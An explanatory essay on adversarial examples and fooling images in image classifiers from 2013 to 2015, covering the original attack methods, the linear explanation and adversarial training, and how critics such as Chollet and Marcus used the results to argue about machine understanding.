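# Adversarial Examples (2013–2015) as Evidence on Whether Deep Networks Understand

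## The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, though a person sees no relevant change. The term dates from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, reported that the strongest image-recognition networks of the time would label a school bus or a small dog as an ostrich after pixel changes that nobody could see. Two more papers on related failures came out a year later, and people soon cited all three in a larger argument about whether deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples) produces any understanding, and whether it could lead to general AI. Understanding, in that argument, means choosing a label based on the properties that make a thing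 a member of its class, rather than just producing the right label.

### Image classifiers and their test scores

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into a probability for each class in a fixed set. A deep neural network computes these probabilities through a series of layers, each made up of units. A typical unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A final step, the softmax, converts the last layer's scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. This calculation does not guarantee that answers with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

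The weights start as random numbers. Training means running the network on labelled images, computing a loss that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all those directions at once. It can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the image while the weights stay fixed, and the attacks of 2013 depend on this.

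MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs from the web in roughly 22,000 categories. Its annual contest used 1,000 of those categories, with about 1.2 million training images. For both datasets, researchers keep some images out of training and report the network's test accuracy, the share of those images it labels correctly.

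In 2012 a network now called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which takes in 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and passes them through eight layers with 60 million adjustable weights. The contest counted an error when the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning entry, an average over seven such networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. On MNIST the best error rate was already below 0.3%, close to human performance.

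Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled in a later prologue that most vision researchers had assumed nobody could solve the task just by showing a network pictures and the names of the things in them. Once AlexNet had done so, it was natural to conclude that it had learned what those things look like. There was some evidence for this beyond the score. Images that produced similar activity in AlexNet's last hidden layer tended to show the same kind of thing, such as dogs or elephants, even in different poses and with little in common pixel by pixel. Krizhevsky and colleagues called comparing images this way a way to probe the network's "visual knowledge". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) collected other statements of the view. Kriegeskorte had written in 2015 of "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category",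 and LeCun and colleagues had written the same year that middle layers recognise parts of familiar objects and later layers combine the parts.

High test accuracy is little evidence of generality, even in the narrow sense of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, added in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the "human-level" scores of the time overstated the machines' ability. People do badly on obscure ImageNet classes such as the dhole, a wild dog, and the photographs are tidier than those users take with their phones. Goodfellow also said that no one had paid much attention to engineered mistakes earlier because mistakes were the norm until about 2013, so another one was not interesting.

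### Two intriguing properties

In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy says he found the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years. He had planned a paper on it with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on several odd properties of networks, but other contributors dropped out, and most of the paper ended up being about adversarial examples.

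Another finding that survived concerned individual units. Researchers often interpreted a unit by looking for the images that activate it most. If those images had something in common, such as white flowers, they concluded that the unit detects it. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of a layer's units and got groups of images that looked just as coherent. They inferred that meaning resides in the layer's activity as a whole and not in its individual units. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, was wary of both the finding and the practice it criticised. He pointed out in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) that people are very good at reading a theme into random collections. The coherence researchers see in a group of images is therefore weak evidence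 either way.

The better-known finding concerns smoothness. Defenders of deep networks had argued that many layers allow a model to generalise far from its training data, for example to the same object from another viewpoint, where almost every pixel differs. Researchers generally took for granted the easier case, that a network that labels an image correctly will, with high probability, also correctly label any image within some tiny distance of it, because a change too small to see does not change what the image shows. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption.

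### The search for the smallest change

Adding random noise to images and counting the errors would have been a poor test, since the bad inputs might be too rare to hit by chance. The authors searched for them directly. Let $x$ be an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, let $f(x)$ be the label that the network gives it, and let $l$ be some wrong label of the experimenter's choice. The task is to find the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces the wrong label:

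$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The second condition keeps every pixel in the valid range, so the result is still an image.

Solving this exactly is hard, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives a search no slope to follow. The authors replaced the demand for label $l$ with a penalty:

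$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The loss is the same kind used in training, but here it measures how far the network is from answering $l$, and the search adjusts the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that one term keeps the new image close to the original and the other makes the network likely to give the target label. With a large constant $c$, the perturbation stays small and the label may not change, while with a small $c$ the perturbation can grow until it does. The procedure therefore runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows gradients, with different values of $c$ to find a perturbation that only just succeeds. This would give the true minimum if the loss had a single valley, but neural networks have losses with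 many valleys, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation.

The method requires full access to the network's weights. The experimenter chooses a label, such as "ostrich", and an optimiser searches for a change to the image that makes the network output that label, so the experimenter does not have to guess what might cause an error.

### What the search found

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported adversarial examples for every image tested, in every network. The networks included AlexNet, small networks for classifying MNIST digits, and a very large network trained on about ten million YouTube images and used to distinguish cars from other objects.

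For AlexNet, the paper shows photographs that the network labelled correctly next to altered copies that it labelled, in every case, "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers chose the photographs at random and discarded none. The average distortion, meaning the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 steps an ordinary image file uses for each value. The researchers had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print.

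The changes to MNIST digits had to be larger, with an average distortion near 0.06, but the altered digits were still perfectly easy to read. Accuracy on them was 0%, but this means little on its own, since the search stops only when the label is wrong. For comparison, the paper also reports results on digits with so much random Gaussian noise added that a person could barely read them, and the network still got 51% of these right. According to the caption, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. Shalizi's notes give 0.1, but the caption is almost certainly correct, because elsewhere in the paper noise of 0.1 causes fewer than 3% errors in similar networks. The networks could therefore cope with a great deal of random damage to an image, but failed when the change was in a particular direction.

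### Transfer to other networks

The adversarial examples might have exploited weak spots peculiar to one training run's set of 60 million weights, and so revealed little about networks in general. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no images in common. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third, with the same design as the first network, on the second half. They then made adversarial examples for the first network and tested them on the other two.

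At the minimum distortion, the network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.9% of the examples, compared with about 2% of ordinary digits, and the network with different layer sizes misclassified 26.2%. Amplifying each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction raised these error rates to 43% and 98%, respectively. Random noise of the same size produced a 2.7% error rate in the network trained on the other half. For other pairs of networks trained on different halves, the error rates on amplified examples were between 22% and 50%.

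The smallest adversarial examples mostly fool only the network they were made for, but larger perturbations in the same directions often fool other networks too. The cause of the errors must therefore be something the networks share, either in their data or in their training method. These measurements, all from small networks on one easy dataset, could not show which. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) stressed in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that transfer between networks lets an attacker build adversarial examples on a private model and use them against a system whose weights are secret.

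The authors also tried to fix the problem by mixing adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training data. This adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. But as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), it was too slow for wide use because each adversarial example required its own run of the optimiser.

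### Rare but everywhere?

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" raises the question of how a network that generalises well can go wrong on inputs that no one can tell apart from ordinary ones.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers. Between any two points on the number line there is a fraction, but a point picked at random has probability zero of being one. In the same way, an adversarial input might lie next to virtually every image and still almost never turn up in a test set. The reasoning is sound, because a classifier could be wrong on an entire dense set without any effect on its average error, as Martin Azizyan remarked in the discussion of Shalizi's talk. Szegedy and colleagues offered the idea only as a possibility and admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

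The comparison with fractions on a line was less convincing as a description of actual networks. A network's outputs vary continuously with the pixels, so any clear-cut adversarial example is surrounded by a small region of others, whereas no stretch of the number line contains only fractions. In the transfer experiment, the original network still misclassified all the examples when their distortion was well beyond the minimum, and a tiny isolated pocket of error would not have extended that far.

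"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reported attacks on plain linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers and only add up weighted pixels. One of these fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two of the deeper networks. Linear models with a stronger penalty on large weights took more distortion to fool, but they also misread more ordinary digits. A linear classifier divides the space of images with flat boundaries, which leave no room for scattered pockets of any kind. Since one failed at about the same distortion as deep networks, depth is probably not the cause. Many readers missed this, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy complained a year later that people kept interpreting the results as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

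Security researchers had less reason to be surprised. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, had shown that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable, as Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*. Earlier in 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues had used gradients to evade several common types of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. When the machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) made the Szegedy paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, it credited the paper with helping to start the study of adversarial attacks. Biggio and Roli had already objected to dating the field from that paper, since by their count the field began ten years earlier. The Szegedy paper was new in its target, a network that most computer vision researchers had just come to believe could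 recognise objects, and in the size of the change, which on photographs was too small for a person to see.

The linear classifiers were the best clue to why deep networks fail on adversarial examples. By the end of 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had dropped the comparison with the rational numbers and argued instead that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models.

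## Fooling images and the linear explanation, 2014–2015

The linear argument appeared in December 2014, the same month as a report of a second kind of failure. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for any images that a network would label with near certainty, rather than altering real ones. The "fooling images" they found look to people like television static or abstract patterns, but networks labelled them as starfish, motorcycles or handwritten digits with more than 99% confidence.

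### Evolving images for a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues tested a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and a smaller network, LeNet, trained on MNIST digits. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the network's outputs. For each class, the algorithm keeps the image with the highest confidence so far. At each step, it picks one of these images at random, alters it randomly and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's current image, it replaces that image.

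The way the algorithm stores an image determines what a random alteration can do. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently, so the images stay irregular. In the indirect encoding, the algorithm stores a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its units apply functions such as sines, which can make a pattern repeat from top to bottom when applied to the vertical position, and Gaussian curves, which can make it symmetrical when applied to the horizontal position. One alteration to the network can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way.

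Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this second encoding to breed pictures of recognisable objects by selecting the ones they liked. AlexNet's labels for these pictures were often related to the names people gave them. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would also produce recognisable images.

On MNIST, both encodings produced images that look nothing like digits but reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the pixel encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of them. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7%, so its confidence could not have been used to tell the patterns from the photographs.

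A third method, gradient ascent, does use the network's weights. As in the 2013 attacks, it follows gradients, changing all the pixels slightly at each step to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. The search started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. The pixel encoding's low scores on ImageNet therefore probably reflect a weak search rather than a shortage of fooling images.

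Some of the images also transferred between networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns for one copy of AlexNet and tested them on a second copy that differed only in its random starting weights. The two copies gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both were over 99% confident on just 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper network from Google, gave the same label to about a fifth, which is far above chance with 1,000 classes.

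### Local features and global structure

The patterns were related to their labels. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on white, the one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. People who know the label can often see why the network assigned it. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, not the rest of the object.

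Many images repeated such a feature. This might have been a by-product of the encoding, which favours repetition, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the network again. Its confidence fell for many images, but only slightly. They concluded that the networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should become less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears.

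The experiment shows that extra copies count as extra evidence. It gives weaker support to the claim about global structure, because the drops were small and the search had selected the images for high confidence. It did not test whether the arrangement of parts matters in ordinary photographs.

### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach the network to reject fooling images. They added a class for these images to the training data, trained a new network and ran the evolutionary search against it. They did this for 15 rounds on MNIST, but the search still found images that fooled the network. The network's median confidence in these images fell below 80% in two rounds but was 99.15% in the last, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

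On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the fooling class, so it had learned the general look of images made by pattern-producing networks. Nguyen and colleagues did not report testing whether it resisted images from gradient ascent, which look quite different.

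In a 2015 NVIDIA interview, *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, the three researchers said that none of their remedies had worked and called fooling "a deep problem that does not afford an easy solution". That understates their own ImageNet result, but later work supports their pessimism. *SPOOF* (2025) describes a simple hill-climbing search that still finds high-confidence fooling images, almost entirely blank, for a range of classifiers.

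Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that the networks are discriminative models. Such a model learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$, and so divides up the entire space of possible images, including vast regions with no training images. An image can lie deep inside the "starfish" region, and so get high confidence, while being far from every photograph of a starfish. A generative model learns the joint probability $p(x,y)$, which also gives $p(x)$, the probability of the image occurring. If $p(x)$ is tiny, the system could discount its label. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

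### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a linear classifier with $n$ inputs. Call the weights $w$, the image $x$ and the perturbation $\eta$. The new score is

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The perturbation that raises the score most moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, which is written $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Every pixel then adds to the score, and if $m$ is the average size of a weight, the total shift is

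$$w^\top\eta = \epsilon m n$$

The limit $\epsilon$ on each pixel does not depend on the number of pixels, but the shift grows with it.

Consider a hypothetical linear classifier with AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$. The perturbation shifts its score by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, an image with a score of −5 has a probability of 0.7%. The perturbation raises the score to 5.5 and the probability to 99.6%. If each pixel instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, the effects nearly cancel, and the typical shift is only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n} \approx 0.03$. This would explain why the networks of 2013 tolerated heavy random noise but failed on tiny chosen changes.

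Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they are close enough. The most popular kind of unit passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, and researchers chose it because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If a network is roughly linear around a given image, a single gradient should be enough to attack it:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

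Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one pass of backpropagation.

In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The MNIST tests used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. A deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

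The success of a single straight step is good evidence for the linear account. The experimenters also varied $\epsilon$ along the chosen direction and found that the network's scores changed nearly linearly, with wrong answers over long, unbroken ranges. This does not fit Szegedy's conjecture that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, scattered as densely as fractions on the number line. It also makes transfer less puzzling, since any perturbation in roughly the right direction is enough. If networks trained on one task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should also make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time.

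### The first practical adversarial training

The fast method made it cheap to produce new adversarial examples throughout training. The experimenters trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on perturbed images:

$$\tilde J = \tfrac12 J(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\;x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

The maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90% on adversarial examples.

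The 17.9% error rate applies only to this one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, later found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations overfit to them and have no resistance to an attack that takes many small steps. Even against the one-step attack, the maxout network's remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%.

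### Replies to the fooling-image paper

The linear account also covers fooling images, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called "rubbish class examples". A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a point far from all the data will often get a confident label. To show how easily this happens, they fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST, without searching for fooling inputs, and counted any label with a probability above 50% as an error. One was a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The table gives the error rates for noise and for adversarial examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with the average confidence of the wrong answers in brackets where the paper reports it.

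| Model trained on MNIST | Errors on Gaussian noise | Errors on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network (deep) | 98.35% (92.8%) | 89.4% (97.6%) |
| Shallow linear classifier | 59.8% (70.8%) | 99.9% (79.3%) |
| RBF network | 0% | 55.4% (1.2%) |
| Generatively trained network | not reported | 97.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues had tested only deep networks, but the shallow linear classifier also failed on noise, though less often, so depth does not explain these failures, just as it does not explain adversarial examples. The RBF network also supports the linear explanation, because it is the least linear model in the table and assigns almost no confidence to its mistakes. It is not a practical substitute, since it generalises poorly and attempts to train deeper networks of this kind failed.

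The noise experiment is less convincing as evidence that fooling images don't require a clever search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls the evolutionary algorithms "overkill", but concedes that ImageNet might need them. A 50% confidence threshold is much easier to pass than 99.99%. About two thirds of the values in the noise also fall outside the range from black to white, so the samples are not valid images. And noise does not let the experimenter choose the label. Of the maxout network's false digits, 45.3% were fives and none were eights. To get a chosen class, the experimenters added one gradient step to the noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this worked on 75.3% of attempts.

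The generatively trained network misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of adversarial examples, so generative training is not enough by itself to prevent these errors. This result is relevant to Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis but does not test it directly, because the experiment used adversarial examples instead of fooling images and did not include their proposed step of using $p(x)$ to reject unlikely inputs.

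Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, came closer to testing that proposal, and their results counted against it. They trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs, so a rule that rejects images with a low $p(x)$ would have accepted the house numbers. A different form of the hypothesis has more support. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified each input by choosing the label under which a generative model fit it best. This method outperformed standard discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data, although none of the five involves fooling images.

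### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the derivation. The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but the score $w^\top x$ is also a sum over $n$ inputs. If both grow at the same rate, enlarging the image does not increase the shift relative to the score. They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many inputs, and training a linear classifier on each version. In both cases, causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required an average change of about 0.16 per pixel.

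They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In every image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. Its answer changes only when the right half is turned past mid-grey, and a person would then agree with the new label.

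Both objections concern the smallest per-pixel change that flips a linear classifier's decision, which is the size of its score divided by $mn$, the sum of the weights' sizes. In the black-and-white problem this is about 0.5. In the invented example above it is $5/1{,}505$, or about 0.003, because the score is tiny compared with what the weights could produce if every pixel lined up with them. Many inputs and linear behaviour therefore make adversarial examples possible but do not guarantee them. The classifier must also rely on directions in which the images vary little. Tanay and Griffin describe such a classifier as having a tilted boundary, one that separates the classes correctly but runs very close to the data. They suspected that overfitting causes the tilt in deep networks, but showed this only for linear classifiers.

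Image size still has some effect despite this objection. Enlarging a digit copies information that is already there, so the score grows along with the weights. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that standard practice gives units with more inputs smaller starting weights, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the scores at a constant scale. The shift then grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. In the invented example, it would be about 2.7 instead of 10.5. They proved this growth for untrained networks of most common designs and found in experiments that it persists after training, though strong regularisation weakens it. The linear explanation therefore still holds in a corrected form, as one part of the cause. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*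 (2026) reviews both accounts before proposing another, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) still found "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism".

### What the authors concluded

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains the harshest verdict of the period on what classifiers learn. It argues that even models with excellent test scores are not learning the "true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. They have built a "Potemkin village", a façade that looks right on naturally occurring data but proves fake on other inputs. The closing discussion adds that labeling test data correctly does not show that a model truly understands its task.

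This verdict applies to "modern machine learning techniques" in general, including shallow ones. The same paper calls the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided". A shallow linear model cannot stay constant around each training image and also give different answers for different images. A network with at least one hidden layer can, because the universal approximation theorem shows that, with enough units, it can approximate any function as closely as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a resistant function, and ordinary training does not require one. The paper leaves open whether to correct the models point by point, as adversarial training does, or to regard the whole family as "intrinsically flawed" and look for ways to train less linear ones.

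Nguyen and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that their results reveal differences between human and computer vision and "raise questions about the generality of DNN [deep neural network] computer vision". They used "generality" narrowly, to mean accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. They also warned that someone could use fooling images against security cameras or driverless cars. Neither paper includes a conclusion about whether deep learning could lead to general AI.

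## How critics and defenders used the results, 2014–2019

Journalists and bloggers were quicker than the researchers to draw broad conclusions. In June 2014 the data-science website KDnuggets published *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* by Ran Bi, a master's student. Bi described Szegedy's adversarial examples as a flaw in "almost every deep neural network", did not mention that linear classifiers had failed too, and ended by asking whether such images also exist for the human brain. Much of the early argument was about whether the problem is specific to deep networks and whether people share it.

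*State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures* (2015), a Wired article that Slate reprinted that January, brought fooling images to a wider public. It concluded that computer vision and human vision are "nothing alike". This was too strong even for the article's own examples, since people who squint at the yellow and black bars can see why a network labelled them a school bus. It also reported that pure static "routinely" fooled networks with over 99% certainty, but Nguyen and colleagues' evolved static exceeded 99% certainty for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

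Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, gave a more careful account in the same article. He thought that a network learns several visual cues for each class, some familiar to people and some not. Abstract images that looked nothing alike had all been labelled "lizard", which suggests that any one of several cues can be enough for a confident answer. When Clune presented the work at a machine-learning conference in Montreal the month before, experienced researchers mostly found the results understandable, while newer ones were surprised that such powerful systems could be so plainly wrong. Clune thought this was because the field had changed, with many newcomers using ready-made trained networks instead of building their own.

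In his notes, Shalizi considered the two kinds of failure together and concluded that the boundaries people draw between categories are "nothing at all like" those of deep networks. This is right about unusual images, but on ordinary photographs the boundaries mostly agree, or the networks would not have scored well on tests. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes a related objection to the common practice in computer vision of judging how similar two images look to people by how similar the network's activity is for each. Two images that look identical can end up in different classes, so AlexNet's grouping of dogs with dogs and elephants with elephants was weaker evidence of visual knowledge than it had seemed.

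Shalizi thought it "entirely possible" that any method working with very many features is vulnerable, not just deep networks, and suggested trying the attack on a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already done so in 2013. Shalizi also suggested that the training objective might be at fault, in which case the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". Even ten million images leave large gaps between them in the space of possible images, and the objective does not require stable answers in those gaps.

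The same search would be hard to run on people, who do not report a numerical confidence for every label. Shalizi pointed to a 1984 study of macaques by Desimone and colleagues, in which some brain cells that respond to faces also responded to faces with rearranged features or bars drawn across them. He wrote that one could, in principle, evolve images to excite those cells.

### The exchange on KDnuggets

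Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, responded to the wave of bad press in the KDnuggets article *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*. He argued that nearly all machine-learning methods are open to such attacks. Setting one numerical feature to an extreme value can reverse the answer of a logistic regression with thousands of features, and switching a single feature can do the same to a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions. Fooling images did not surprise him either, since any linear classifier will have points that are far from both its boundary and any data.

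Lipton's examples of altered inputs are weaker than Szegedy's because an extreme value in one feature is not a small change. He acknowledged that pixels differ because their values have fixed limits. But his conclusion was correct, as the linear classifiers in Szegedy's paper had shown. He added that the results shock only people with an "unrealistic expectation" that these networks exhibit human-like cognition.

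The site's editor then asked Goodfellow to expand on his comments under the post. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow agreed that the problem is not special to deep learning. His group had produced adversarial examples for every model it had tested, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Deep networks with adversarial training were the most resistant models it had studied. He disagreed with Lipton about the practical danger. Lipton had written that an attacker needs access to the model, but an attacker can instead make adversarial examples on another model and transfer them to the target.

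Goodfellow also rejected the idea that nobody knows whether human brains make similar mistakes. He argued that if brains had the same weakness, the images would fool people too, and we would experience them as optical illusions.

People's immunity to these images does not rule out other images, made for the human visual system, that would fool them, because adversarial images may not transfer between very different systems. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, the smallest perturbations rarely fooled even a network of the same design trained on other digits, and a brain differs from AlexNet far more than those two networks differed from each other. Later experiments on human viewers further complicated the contrast between people and machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, for example, found that people can often anticipate a machine's wrong label. But Goodfellow's argument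 required only that people recognise the altered panda, which shows that recognising it is possible. He thought machine learning should aim for that instead of settling for systems that detect such images and refuse to label them.

Goodfellow expected a solution to be difficult to find. His group had tried noise, generative models, averaging several models, averaging several glimpses of an image and penalising large weights, and none had solved the problem. Still, he hoped that further research would give learning algorithms "a more accurate understanding of the tasks they solve". He thus treated understanding as something that networks could have in varying degrees and that better training could improve.

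### Chollet and Marcus on the route to general AI

François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the widely used neural-network library Keras, was much more pessimistic. In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), he took the panda that a network labels "gibbon" as evidence of brittleness and of a "deep difference" between the network's calculations and human perception. He concluded that deep-learning models have no understanding of their input, "at least not in any human sense".

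Chollet's argument depends little on the panda example. His main reason was that people come to understand pictures and words by moving, sensing and acting in the world, which the models have never done. If understanding requires that experience, a classifier that nobody could fool would lack it too. The panda would then only illustrate his conclusion, and making classifiers more resistant to attack could not count against it.

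Chollet also distinguished "local generalization", which covers only situations very close to past data, from the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations unlike any they have met. He wrote that a deep network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and succeeded within a few attempts. He concluded that deep networks were "still very far from human-level AI".

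Nguyen and colleagues had questioned the generality of deep networks only in a narrow sense, their accuracy on kinds of input unlike the training data. From there, Chollet questioned whether deep learning could lead to general AI, a broader sense of generality. He also argued that a deep network is a chain of continuous geometric transformations, that most programs cannot take this form, and that more layers and more data would help only superficially. He predicted that even millions of examples would not teach a deep-learning model to turn a product description into working code, a forecast that later language models proved wrong.

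Adversarial examples also fit the idea of local generalization less well than they seem to. The altered panda is far closer to the original photograph, pixel by pixel, than one ordinary photograph of a panda is to another. Networks handle the variation between ordinary photographs but fail on the much smaller alteration, so distance from the training data alone cannot explain their errors.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, criticized deep learning more broadly in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018). Chollet and Lipton both commented on a draft. Marcus listed ten concerns, including the need for vast amounts of data, poor transfer to changed tasks and difficulty in telling causes from correlations. The ninth was that deep-learning systems handle much of a problem well but are "easily fooled", so people often cannot fully trust their answers.

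Marcus credited Szegedy and colleagues with perhaps the first demonstration, and added that four years of active research had produced no robust solution. His other examples of fooled vision systems are a mixture:

- Nguyen and colleagues' striped patterns, which networks labelled as school buses.
- A parking sign covered in stickers, which a captioning system by Vinyals and colleagues described as a well-stocked refrigerator.
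- Lightly defaced stop signs that a network took for speed-limit signs, from Evtimov and colleagues.
- 3D-printed turtles that a network took for rifles, from Athalye and colleagues.
- A news story about British police software that confused sand dunes with nudes.

The stop signs and turtles were deliberate attacks, while nobody engineered the refrigerator caption or the police software's mistakes. All these failures support the practical point that such systems are unreliable, but they may not all have the same cause.

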